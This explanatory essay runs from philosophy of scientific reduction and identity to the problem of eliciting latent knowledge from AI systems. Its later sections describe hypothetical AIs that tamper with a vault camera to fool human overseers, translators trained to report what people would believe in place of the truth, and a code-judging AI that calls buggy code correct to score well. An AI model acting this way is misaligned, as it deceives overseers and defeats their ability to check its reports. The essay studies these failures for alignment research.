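1. Pain is the state that plays a certain causal role: injury brings it about, and it makes people wince and protect the injured part.
2. In humans, the state that plays this role is the firing of C-fibres.
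3. So in humans, pain is the firing of C-fibres.

Line 1 comes from analysing the concept of pain and line 2 from neuroscience. Line 3 follows logically from them, so nobody has to adopt it as a separate hypothesis. Kim came to favour a method of this kind, although he doubted that it could account for how pain feels. The method still needs some bridge laws, because "injury" and "wince" are not terms of neuroscience, and establishing line 2 means linking them to events in tissue, nerves and muscles.

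The words "in humans" also matter, because an octopus may be able to feel pain with a very different nervous system. If so, "pain if and only if C-fibres fire" is false across species, and Causey's test does not apply. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that this is normal outside physics, because sciences such as psychology group events that have nothing in common physically. Each case of pain could be a physical event even if no physical attribute is shared by them all. One response is to reduce pain separately in each species. Another is to accept one-way links, so that C-fibres firing is enough for pain but not necessary. *Nagel on reduction* defends Nagel's decision to allow such links and argues that objections from cases like the octopus are misplaced.

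### Why a correlation may be enough

Sheykh Rezaee accepts that identities differ from correlations but denies that this matters for reduction. He thinks a bridge law needs evidence but not an explanation. To derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's mechanics, for example, physicists need extra premises, such as that the planets don't pull on one another, which is only approximately true. Nobody demands an explanation of these premises before accepting the reduction. Physicists also use basic laws and well-tested experimental laws without being able to explain them, and Sheykh Rezaee sees no reason to treat bridge laws differently. He even rejects Sklar's view of the two conductivities, since he thinks that having a third theory that accounts for both does not prevent us from reducing one to the other.

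Causey also argues that identities of attributes are not needed to simplify our picture of the world, and McCauley agrees that simplicity is the wrong aim. The purpose of connecting theories is to explain more, not to shorten the list of what exists. McCauley calls Causey's model the most restrictive so far, and notes that even the reduction of chemical bonding to the theory of atoms has trouble meeting its demands.

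Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues defend Nagel in a similar way. They maintain that the supposed problems with his model either disappear on inspection or are real philosophical questions that don't refute it. Whether a bridge law states an identity could be a question of that sort. Physicists could derive the gas law before philosophers settle what temperature is. Colin Klein's 2009 defence of Nagel concerns the condition that every term must have a link to the reducing theory. Critics had called Nagel's version of this condition too permissive. Klein replied that their arguments count at most against Nagel's idea that explanation is deduction, and not against the condition itself.

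*Supervenient Bridge Laws* (1978) takes a position in between, arguing that bridge laws are true in every possible world in which the reducing theory is true, but need not state identities. On this view, the link between molecular energy and temperature could not fail while the laws of mechanics stayed the same, even if temperature and energy were two attributes. The Wiedemann–Franz law doesn't meet this standard, since it fails in some materials while the laws that govern electrons stay the same.

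Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what a reduction should do. Causey wanted to unify science so that only the laws of the most basic theory were left unexplained, and a correlation defeats that purpose because it is one more law to explain. Kim wanted to know why pain exists at all in a world of nerves and molecules, which a correlation doesn't explain. Nagel wanted to explain the laws of one science by those of another. Van Basshuysen (2014), in *Nagelian Reduction and Coherence*, considers a further goal that he finds in the work of Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues, which is to make two theories more coherent with each other. A well-supported correlation can serve that goal, because it lets evidence about molecules bear on claims about heat.

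### What keeps the two together?

Causey's test can't prove an identity, but we can still use the idea behind it to ask, of any link fitted to data, what keeps the two things together and whether that could stop. An engineer who asked this about the Wiedemann–Franz law would see why not to use it on diamond, without needing any theory of reduction.

When the link is between an AI's internal states and human terms, the situation that the model state represents may be identical to the situation that the owner is asking about. The pattern of activations itself is not identical to the object it represents, such as a diamond.

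A viewer's belief about where the diamond is stays correct only as long as the camera works, nobody has tampered with the picture, and the viewer interprets it correctly. A thief can make the belief false by breaking any one of these conditions.

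## What an identity and a correlation each imply about unchecked cases

If A and B are the same thing, whatever is true of A is also true of B. Philosophers call this Leibniz's law, or the indiscernibility of identicals. It lets people draw conclusions about cases they haven't checked. For example, electromagnetic theory implies that electromagnetic waves carry momentum, so if light is such a wave, it must push on whatever it hits. Pyotr Lebedev measured this push around 1900. Someone who believed only that light always accompanies an electromagnetic wave could have attributed the push to the wave and drawn no conclusion about light's momentum.

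A single difference refutes an identity, because if something is true of A and false of B, they are two things. But the difference has to be in the things themselves, not in what people believe about them. A cook may know that a stove is hot without knowing anything about molecules, but this doesn't show that heat and molecular motion are distinct.

The converse principle, that A and B are identical if they share all their properties, is less useful here because nobody can check every property. A finite list of matches cannot show that A and B share them all.

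### Why a true identity has no exceptions

Saul Kripke argued that if A is B, there is no possible situation in which A is anything else. His argument requires both terms to be rigid designators, which means that each refers to the same thing in every possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* gives his classic example, which uses the ancient names for the evening star and the morning star:

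1. "Hesperus" refers to a particular planet, and so does "Phosphorus". When we describe imaginary situations with these names, we are still talking about those planets.
2. Astronomers discovered that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus.
3. A situation with Hesperus but without Phosphorus would therefore have Venus in it and also not have Venus in it, which is impossible.

So the identity could not have been false, although it was a discovery.

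Many descriptions are not rigid. Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals, but as Kripke (1980) points out in *Naming and Necessity*, he could have existed without inventing them. "Franklin is the inventor of bifocals" is therefore true but has possible exceptions. Similarly, the diamond in the vault may tonight be the bright object in the middle of the camera's picture, but if a thief swaps it for a piece of glass, that bright object is the glass. An identity rules out exceptions only if its terms are rigid.

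Kripke extended the argument from names to terms for kinds, such as "water" and "heat". Notes on Kripke from the University of Notre Dame raise two doubts. His examples don't all look like identities (he includes "cats are animals", although most animals are not cats), and it is not obvious what it means for a general term to be rigid. If the extension works, neither heat nor molecular motion could exist without the other.

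The argument shows that an identity has no exceptions if it is true, but not that any particular identity is true. It also makes a false identity easier to refute, since even one possible exception is enough.

### Heat and the feeling of heat

Kripke explained why it seems easy to imagine heat turning out to be something other than molecular motion by looking at how people come to refer to heat. They feel a certain sensation and use "heat" for whatever causes it. This fixes what the word refers to but does not define heat as the cause of that sensation, since a fire would make the Earth hot even if nobody were there to feel it.

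The sensation can also be misleading. Chilli peppers make the mouth burn even when the food is cold, because they contain a chemical that activates the same nerve endings as heat does. Kripke imagined creatures that get our sensation of heat from something else and don't get it from rapidly moving molecules. Even if they called that other thing "heat", it would not be heat, and heat would still be molecular motion. Someone who thinks that heat might have turned out to be something else is imagining a case like this, in which the sensation has a different cause.

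Kripke held that the same explanation is not available for pain. A person can have the sensation of heat without any heat, but the sensation of pain is itself pain. If C-fibres could fire in a creature that felt no pain, the firing and the pain could not be identical. Kripke thought that such a case seems possible, and that no one had explained this impression away. He didn't regard this as a proof, but he thought it counted heavily against the usual forms of materialism.

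The camera's picture relates to the diamond roughly as the sensation of heat relates to heat. People who label videos say "the diamond is in the vault" when they see it there. The picture helps them identify the situation, but their statement is about the diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the picture stays the same but the statement becomes false. A translator whose answers depend on the picture would have learned how people recognise the situation instead of the situation itself.

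### Predicting what nobody has measured

Leibniz's law also explains how an identity that scientists propose early can guide their research, as McCauley said it often does. Bechtel and McCauley (1999), in *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)*, point out that what researchers learn about a process under one description must also hold under the other, so findings in each science suggest what to look for in the other. They cite the success of such predictions in reply to the objection that evidence can only show a correlation between mind and brain.

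Their main example is vision. In the late 19th century, anatomists traced a path from the eyes to the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, and doctors found that damage there impaired sight. Most researchers identified visual processing with activity in this lobe, although David Ferrier argued for a part of the parietal lobe. What we see is laid out in space, so if the majority were right, one might expect some trace of that layout in the occipital lobe. Doctors who studied soldiers with head wounds in the Russo-Japanese War and the First World War did find that the place of the wound corresponded to the part of the visual field the soldier had lost.

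Later work showed that the identity needed correcting. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to bars at particular angles. Recognising a face takes much more than detecting bars, so they concluded that V1 handles only an early stage of vision. Researchers then found other areas with cells that respond to the wavelength of light or to movement in a particular direction, and they replaced the V1 identity with several more detailed ones. Mortimer Mishkin and Leslie Ungerleider's proposal that there are separate pathways for what an object is and where it is also led psychologists to develop behavioural measures, such as speed of processing, that could show the difference in healthy people.

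One objection is that these hypotheses were never identities. "Visual processing happens in V1" is a claim about where a process takes place, and such a claim could have guided the same experiments. The objection is a fair criticism of the theory's name. But a mere correlation between seeing and activity in the occipital lobe would have given researchers much less to work with. It would have led them to expect the activity whenever someone sees, but given them no reason to expect an orderly map of the visual field rather than a scrambled one.

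### What a clean test establishes

A correlation supports predictions about the pairing itself, but only to the extent that the checked cases are a guide to the unchecked ones. We can calculate that extent exactly. Take two mappings from cases to answers, such as one that gives a translator's answers and one that gives the true answers. Their disagreement region, R, is the set of cases on which they differ. Let P be the distribution from which a tester draws cases, and P(R) the chance that a case drawn from P falls in R.

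Suppose the tester draws n cases independently and finds no disagreement. If P(R) were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. If p is 3/n or more, that chance is below 5%, so 3/n is an upper bound on P(R) at 95% confidence.

Drug safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that such a trial does not show that the drug is free of the side effect. Kaur (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at this level of confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. With 10,000 such trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%.

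Trials without failures are weaker evidence about rarer failures. By Kaur's calculation, 520 such trials cut the odds that a model fails 1% of the time rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but they cut the odds that it fails 0.1% of the time rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3.

The rule of three also assumes that the tester chose n in advance. Developers often keep testing until the results look good enough, which can invalidate such a bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. The paper tests the bound on records of real coding-agent sessions, in which it distinguishes 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a kind of failure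 not seen before.

None of these bounds identifies the cases in R. Suppose a robbery occurs in one in 10,000 cases under P, and the translator is wrong about every robbery and right about everything else. A test of 10,000 cases would still show no errors about 37% of the time.

### When the cases come from somewhere else

The cases that a translator meets in use usually follow a different distribution, Q. Let B be the largest ratio by which Q favours any case over P, so that Q(x) ≤ B·P(x) for every case x. Adding this up over all the cases in R gives

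Q(R) ≤ B·P(R).

Hagmann, Staniek and Riezler (2025), in *Compositionality in Time Series*, prove a more general result of this kind for a predictor's average error. Their proof assumes that the relation between a case and its correct answer is the same under both distributions.

With n = 10,000 clean cases, P(R) is at most 0.0003. If B is 100, Q(R) is at most 0.03, so the translator could be wrong in up to three of every 100 new cases.

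A tester can guarantee a value of B by drawing some of the test cases from Q, a method Li and colleagues describe. If one test case in 100 comes from Q, no case can be more than 100 times as likely under Q as in the test. About 100 of the 10,000 test cases then come from Q, and applying the rule of three to those alone gives 3/100, or 3% again, so the other 9,900 cases don't improve the guarantee.

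Often there is no finite B. Suppose that the only difference between test nights and later nights is in the outdoor temperature, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees in the tests and 11 degrees later, with the same average. The ratio of Q to P then grows without limit for extreme temperatures. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, call a uniform limit on the ratio a stringent condition, and also study a weaker one, in which the average of the squared ratio under P is at most some number V². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gives

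Q(R) ≤ √(V²·P(R)).

For the two bell curves, V² is about 1.02, so 10,000 tests without a failure bound Q(R) at about 1.8%. This is much weaker than the 0.03% bound under P, even though the two distributions are nearly the same.

In practice, people usually have to estimate the ratio. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that corrections based on such estimates can be fragile, even when the change in distribution seems minor.

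The bounds also require P to give some probability to everything that can occur under Q. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) makes this its main assumption. Suppose nobody tampers with the camera in any case that P covers, but a thief does on one night in 50 once the system is in use. Those nights have probability zero under P, so neither B nor V² exists. The translator may be right or wrong on all of them, and ten million clean tests from P would not show which. If the owner asks only about nights like these, Q(R) could be anything from 0 to 1.

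### Links that hold everywhere

If a translator reports the same property that the question is about, R is empty, so Q(R) is zero for every Q, even one made up entirely of nights with a thief.

A correlation that always holds also has this advantage. In Newton's physics, an object's inertial mass measures how strongly it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments have found no difference between the two values. Someone who weighs an object to find out how hard it will be to push gets the right answer whether the two masses are one attribute or two that always match.

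The encyclopedia article *Reduction* contrasts identities with correlations that hold because of the laws of nature. If such a law has no exceptions, no physically possible case falls in R, so Q(R) is zero for any Q that could actually arise. Kripke's argument implies that an identity also holds in imaginary worlds with different laws, but translators are used only in the actual world.

Someone who only wants true answers therefore needs to know whether a link holds everywhere or depends on local conditions. The Wiedemann–Franz law and the accuracy of a viewer's belief about the diamond both depend on local conditions. Causey's test helps here too, because the causal explanation it requires usually reveals those conditions.

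### The electrons in a copper pan

People can be wrong about which links are identities. Suppose we treat the bridge law from the gas-law derivation, (2/3)E = kT, as an identity for all matter, so that temperature *is* the mean kinetic energy of the particles multiplied by 2/(3k). The law then has to give the right temperature for every collection of particles, including the free electrons in a copper pan.

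No two electrons can be in the same quantum state, so they fill the available states from the lowest energy upwards. For this reason, as the University of Texas' *Conduction Electrons in Metal* explains, free electrons in a metal have a large mean energy even at absolute zero. The table in HyperPhysics' *Fermi Energies, Fermi Temperatures, and Fermi Velocities* puts the highest filled level in copper at 7.00 electronvolts (eV). The mean energy of free electrons is three fifths of that, or 4.2 eV, so the supposed identity gives

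T = 2E/(3k) = (2 × 4.2 eV)/(3 × 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV/K) ≈ 32,500 K.

In a copper pan at room temperature, the electrons are in thermal equilibrium with the rest of the metal, so their temperature is about 300 K. The formula gives a temperature more than 100 times higher, well above copper's melting point of about 1,358 K. Its answer would barely change if we cooled the pan to near absolute zero, because the electrons would keep most of their energy. Nave, in *Fermi Energies for Metals*, compares copper's Fermi energy of 7 eV with the typical thermal energy at 300 K, which is 0.026 eV. This thermal energy is enough to affect only a tiny fraction of the electrons.

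This one case refutes the identity by Leibniz's law. *Reduction* calls the claim that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy "deeply problematic". Kripke's looser claim that "heat is molecular motion" doesn't state this equation, so copper doesn't refute it directly.

Physicists define temperature by how a system's entropy S changes with its energy U when its volume and number of particles are held constant: 1/T = ∂S/∂U. This definition implies that (2/3)E = kT for a gas of widely spaced molecules, but not for the crowded electrons in copper. The equation is the standard example of an identity in the literature on reduction, but as a general link between energy and temperature, it depends on local conditions. Experiments on ordinary gases could not have shown this because those conditions were always present.

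### Green and grue

Evidence E favours an identity over a correlation only if the identity makes E more probable:

odds after E = odds before E × Pr(E | identity)/Pr(E | correlation).

Both hypotheses predict the same results for ordinary gases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and testing more of these gases doesn't change the odds. The hypotheses differ over copper, where the identity predicts 32,500 K and a correlation limited to ordinary gases makes no prediction.

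The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how general this problem is. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit all the evidence. They differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before 2100, so testing more emeralds this year can't show which is true.

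"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise.

Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because people have relied on it in many past predictions that came true. This gives people a reason to trust their familiar words, but no reason to expect that a neural network trained on their answers will learn the rule they had in mind when another rule fits those answers just as well.

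## Training a translator on checked answers

Light is an electromagnetic wave, but no pattern of activations is a tree. When a network processes a video of a tree, its activations represent the tree, somewhat as a map represents a town. This limits the comparison with bridge laws. Two steps lead from a model state to a human term, and only the second can be an identity:

1. The model state represents something in the world. This link is causal and it can fail, since fog or a faulty camera may put a network into the state that represents a tree when there is no tree.
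2. What the state represents is what the human term refers to. The AI may classify plants in a way that no botanist would, but the object it represents in the middle of the garden can still be the very object that the owner calls a tree.

An answer can be wrong because the AI's world model is wrong or because the translator misreports what the model represents. If a thief's fake diamond fools the AI as well as the owner, even a translator that faithfully reports the world model will give a false answer. If the world model represents the theft but the translator still reports a diamond, the translation is at fault. Training the translator better can correct only this second kind of error.

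### What makes a state represent a diamond

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan calls a physical state that represents something a vehicle, and what it represents its content. A state with content can misrepresent the world.

The simplest account of content is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes two problems with this. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain state in an animal's brain, but a fox in poor light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the animal has mistaken the fox for a dog, but if the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog or fox" and the animal has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The other problem is that dogs cause the state by way of an image on the retina, so it isn't clear why the state represents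 the dog and not the image.

In the vault, too, a state that occurs whenever the camera films the diamond might represent the diamond, "the diamond or a good fake", or just a picture that looks like a diamond. In ordinary cases all three are present together. If the state represents only the picture, it is still accurate when a thief holds up a photograph, and the owner learns nothing from reading it that the video doesn't already show.

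Many philosophers therefore look at a state's function, or at how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren (2026) apply this idea to neural networks in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They argue that a correlation between activations and things in the world isn't enough to establish what the activations represent, so researchers also have to trace how later parts of the network use them. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models provide more opportunities for accidental correlations.

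Egan doubts that function is enough either. The state that makes a frog flick out its tongue could represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing, and Egan thinks the right choice depends on what a researcher wants to explain. If so, the vault owner's purpose favours a reading on which the photograph counts as an error. By contrast, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that, by the leading theories of representation, there is strong evidence that language models have internal states that represent the world.

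Christiano and colleagues describe a clear case of an AI knowing something, but they don't offer a general theory or definition of knowledge. In such a case, some feature of the AI's computation must be robustly correlated with what the question is about, and this correlation must be part of why the AI performs well. For instance, suppose a thief is about to put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, and the AI correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond. The prediction depends on the picture, so something in the computation must track it. A translator that outputs "the diamond is still there" is wrong about a fact that the AI used.

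### A predictor with a second output

Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting such facts out of an AI *eliciting latent knowledge*. The facts are latent in that people can't see them on the video.

The vault's AI has a predictor, which takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, such as closing a door and then turning on an alarm, and predicts the video that would result. The AI searches many such sequences for one whose predicted video people would approve of. This is risky because a plan that protects the diamond and one that swaps it for a convincing fake can produce the same video.

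We can think of the predictor as working in two stages. It first works out what is going on in the vault and then generates the video. The translator is a second output attached to the first stage, so it can use the predictor's account of events as well as the finished video. The developers train it in four steps:

1. They let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. If this AI tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily enough for anyone to notice.
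2. People watch the results and answer questions about them, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers keep only the questions whose answers people are sure of.
3. They adjust the translator until its answers match the checked ones.
4. They then use it with a stronger AI, whose plans people can't follow, and hope that it will still report what the predictor represents.

To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor is a Bayesian network, a set of variables connected by arrows that show which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. A variable might be the voltage on a wire or whether a robber is in the room. The people who label the videos reason with another Bayesian network, which has different variables.

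The direct translator calculates each human variable from the AI's variables. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the AI's network, then predicts what a person who saw them would infer. Real networks are messier than this, but Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, and they see no reason why messiness would make an honest translator easier to train.

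Training favours the human simulator in one respect. The checked answers come from people who watched the videos, and the simulator predicts what such people would say, so it can reproduce their mistakes as well as their correct answers. The direct translator gives the true answer and is penalised whenever the label is wrong. If the labellers never make a mistake, the two score equally.

### The intended map and the indirect map

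Christiano's formal version makes the difference between the two exact. As before, S is the set of states in the human's world model, P gives their probabilities, and O(s) is what the camera would show in state s. S′, P′ and O′ are the AI's counterparts, q is a question, and ω is what the camera actually shows.

The intended map, c, takes each AI state to the human state that describes the same situation:

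c: S′ → S.

A translator that uses it works out how likely each AI state is, converts the result into human states, and reads off the answer:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

The indirect map, c\*, gets from AI states to human states by another route:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

The indirect map takes an AI state, predicts what the camera would show in that state, and then predicts what a person who saw it would believe. This gives a set of probabilities over human states. The map depends on a correlation between situations and the beliefs people form about them. The intended map is like an identity, since the AI state and the human state describe the same situation.

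Four states are enough to show where the maps agree. A room may or may not have a cat in it, and its camera may be working or hacked. A hacked camera always shows a recording of a cat. Suppose the person thinks there is a cat in the room half the time, and that someone hacks the camera one time in 1,000, whether or not the cat is there. The question is "Is there a cat in the room?"

| AI state | Camera shows | Answer using c | Chance of a cat using c\* |
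|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, camera working | Cat | Yes | 99.9% |
| Cat, camera hacked | Cat | Yes | 99.9% |
| No cat, camera working | Empty room | No | 0% |
| No cat, camera hacked | Cat | No | 99.9% |

The 99.9% comes from Bayes' rule. The camera shows a cat whenever there is one, which is half the time. It also shows one when the room is empty and someone has hacked the camera, which is 0.0005 of the time. So the chance that a cat is really there when the camera shows one is 0.5/0.5005.

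If the translator gives the more likely answer, the maps agree in the first three rows, and the disagreement region for this question contains only the fourth. That region is larger for the question "Has someone hacked the camera?" The answer is yes in the second and fourth rows under the intended map, but always no under the indirect map, which gives a chance of hacking of at most 0.2% in every row. One checked case from the second row would therefore be enough to tell the maps apart if the labeller knew about the hacking, but a labeller who has only the video does not know.

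The indirect map is also less confident, giving 99.9% where the intended map gives a definite yes. Christiano notes that a scoring rule that penalises uncertainty could therefore favour the intended map. But a translator that gave whatever answer it expected people to score most highly would score at least as well as either map, and Christiano thinks it would be about as simple as the indirect map.

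Even the intended map loses information. If the AI's world model includes bacteria and the human's doesn't, c has to discard where the bacteria are and keep only what people have words for, such as that Alice is sick. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but he came to think it probably isn't, because events people can't describe are a danger only if they lead to something people can describe.

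### Why the indirect map may be easier to learn

Many rules fit any set of training answers, so which one a network learns depends partly on the training method. Researchers often assume that training favours simple rules, meaning those that take fewer bits to write down. Christiano worried that the indirect map is the simpler of the two.

Write W for the human's world model and W′ for the AI's. The formula for c\* uses only P, O and O′, which are parts of these models. If a system already has both, the indirect map costs almost nothing extra, while c is one more thing to specify:

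- using c\*: W′ + W
- using c: W′ + W + c

On this count, the indirect map always wins. But the AI's world model together with the intended map contains most of what one needs to reconstruct the human's world model. A training method that took advantage of this would not have to specify W separately:

- using c\*: W′ + W
- using c: W′ + c

The intended map now wins if c is shorter than W, but Christiano thought it might still lose. People presumably arrived at their world model by looking for simple ideas that predict what they see, so W should be fairly short. There is no similar reason to expect c to be short, since nobody designed the AI's states to be easy to translate.

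He was not very confident in this argument. W′ should also make W easier to specify, because both describe the same world, but it isn't clear how many bits this saves. c might become short once both models are given, although he found that a bit implausible. He also said that people don't really think the way the formal model assumes, and that someone should check the argument against specific examples.

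Christiano and colleagues give another reason to expect trouble as AI systems grow. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, whose size doesn't depend on the AI, but a direct translator may have to grow with the AI's world model. Counting the people in a room is easy if the AI represents the room as rigid objects, but if it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translator needs more and more rules to find the people. Once the world model is large enough, the direct translator becomes more complex than the human simulator. They concede that this example is not very realistic, and that the translator can't keep growing forever because the physical world has finite complexity.

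A direct translator that answers a single kind of question needs only a few human concepts, while a human simulator needs most of the human's world model to answer any question well. If the predictor is small enough, the direct translator could be the simpler of the two. So the argument from simplicity doesn't always favour the same one, and which is simpler depends on details that nobody has measured.

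### Giving the labellers more knowledge

One possible remedy is for the developers to hack the camera themselves, record whether the cat was there, and train on those cases too. Christiano and colleagues consider a version in which one person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then supplies the correct answers.

Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of a few and exploits number 9. An observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A translator that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, so training will reject it.

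Training will not rule out a translator that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100. This translator detects everything the operator can do. It fails later, when a stronger AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants might then teach people such facts, so that the labellers could recognise these attacks as well. But a predictor may learn useful facts about transistors in training with far fewer resources than any assistant would need to discover and explain them. If so, the assistants will fall behind unless developers devote far more resources to them than to the predictor. The translator could then learn to simulate the best-informed people that the developers' resources allow, and it would miss whatever those people miss.

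A third proposal is for people to adopt whichever world model predicts the videos best. But that model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people would then need a translator to use the model they had adopted.

In each case, better labels rule out one simulator but leave another that copies the better-informed labeller. This is still progress, because it takes a cleverer attack to make the new simulator give wrong answers. Better labels would solve the problem entirely if the labellers could recognise every attack the AI might make.

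*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to go beyond the best available labeller. During training, developers tell a language model which level of oversight applies, from weak to strong. In use, they ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, hoping the model will continue the pattern.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raised an objection to earlier proposals of this kind. Suppose the developers give each answer a score for the quality of the evaluator who gave it. The simplest way for the model to fit the data may be to learn how the scored answers were produced. If no real evaluator could score 1,000, the most likely explanation for such a score may be a clerical error, and the model would answer as if one had occurred. Appealing to an ideal evaluator seems open to the same objection, because no such evaluator labelled any of the training data.

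### A proposal to penalise sudden jumps

The *ELK prize results* describe a competition held in January and February 2022 by the centre where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report. The centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The judges gave prizes to proposals that they thought overcame every counterexample they had published so far. They then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals, so a prize did not mean that a proposal worked.

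Sam Marks's winning proposal was to require the translator's answers to change gradually. A thief might raise a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it, and then steal the diamond. Raising the screen takes one second on the first attempt and half as long each time after that. If the camera takes 300 frames a second, at least one frame will catch the screen moving on the ninth attempt, when raising it takes 1/256 of a second. On the tenth attempt, the movement lasts 1/512 of a second and can fall entirely between two frames.

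What happens in the vault is almost the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers for both. The human simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts but a safe diamond in the tenth, because the video no longer reveals the thief. The proposal is to find pairs of situations in which the predictor's activations are almost the same, and to penalise a translator for giving very different answers to the two.

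The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor whose activations don't change gradually with the world. If it stores its account of events as a list of sentences, the states for "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word. A faithful translator has to switch answers between these two states, so it gets the penalty. A human simulator's answer may change less, since the video might look the same either way.

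The developers could try to train the predictor to use activations that change gradually, but the world has sudden jumps. A small change in a ball's momentum can decide whether it goes over the edge of a table, and so where it is a few seconds later. The centre could not find a definition of "gradual" that avoided these problems. The proposal may still help with predictors whose activations happen to change gradually. Other constraints might single out the intended map by using different properties of it.

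### Honest answers and true answers

The arguments so far use examples and rough comparisons of complexity. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about part of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

They describe the training environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with nodes for events in the world, the AI's answer, and the score it receives. One version of the diagram shows how the world works, and a second shows the AI's model of the world, which may be wrong. A variable is latent for someone who can't observe it directly. For example, if the developers can't observe whether the sun is shining, the score they give can't depend directly on the sunshine.

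Suppose that the question is about a variable Y and the AI answers y. The answer is *truthful* if Y really is y. It is *honest* if y is the likeliest value of Y according to the AI's own model and what the AI has observed:

Prᴬ(Y = y | observations) ≥ Prᴬ(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ.

Here Prᴬ stands for the probabilities in the AI's model. An honest answer can be false for two reasons, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with a football referee. In the first case, the referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, the referee's call is honest but false, and nobody with the same information could have done better. In the second case, the linesmen are always right, but the referee wrongly believes that someone has bribed them and overrules them. A better model of the world would have prevented this mistake.

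Both sources of error can shrink. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the AI's observations are enough to determine Y, and the AI is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Their proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an AI that performs almost perfectly under a wide range of changes to its environment must have an almost correct causal model of that environment. This suggests that developers can train for honesty by rewarding true answers, but in practice they reward the answers they think are true, which may be wrong.

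### Two theorems about fallible evaluators

Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluator" for whatever checks the answers, which may be a person, a group of people or an automatic test. The AI earns a point if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is an AI that answers with the evaluator's best guess. The human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a human.

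The main example is an AI that judges whether code is correct. A human engineer supplies the labels. In use, the AI will also have to judge adversarial code, which contains faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

The first theorem (5.1) covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. If the mistakes are learnable, every AI that gets the best possible score in training is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.

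Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain kind of bug 60% of the time, and the AI's model represents the bug whenever it is there. Answering "incorrect" would be honest but would earn a point only 40% of the time, while "correct" would earn one 60% of the time, so the best-scoring AI says "correct". If the engineer overlooked the bug only 40% of the time, at random, the honest answer would score better. Dishonesty therefore scores better when the engineer regularly misses a kind of bug, but not necessarily when the mistakes are occasional and careless. This qualifies the earlier point that any labelling mistake favours a simulator, at least when the simulator has to give the evaluator's most likely answer and can't predict each lapse.

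The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet two conditions. The best way to answer must depend on how likely the various events are, and the AI's answer must not affect anything that influences the score. An AI that can persuade the engineer to change a label would break the second condition.

The second theorem (5.2) covers an evaluator who is always right on the training distributions but wrong on some distribution outside them. If the training strategy doesn't distinguish among the AIs that get the best possible score in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

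The proof compares two goals. For the code example, it goes like this:

1. One goal is to say whether the code is correct. The other is to say what the engineer would say about it.
2. The engineer labels every piece of training code correctly, so the same answers achieve both goals, and the training scores can't show which one the AI has.
3. Consider an AI that is good at predicting the engineer's verdict on any code whatever. It gets the best possible score in training.
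4. The training strategy is indifferent between AIs that get the best possible score, so it may produce this one.
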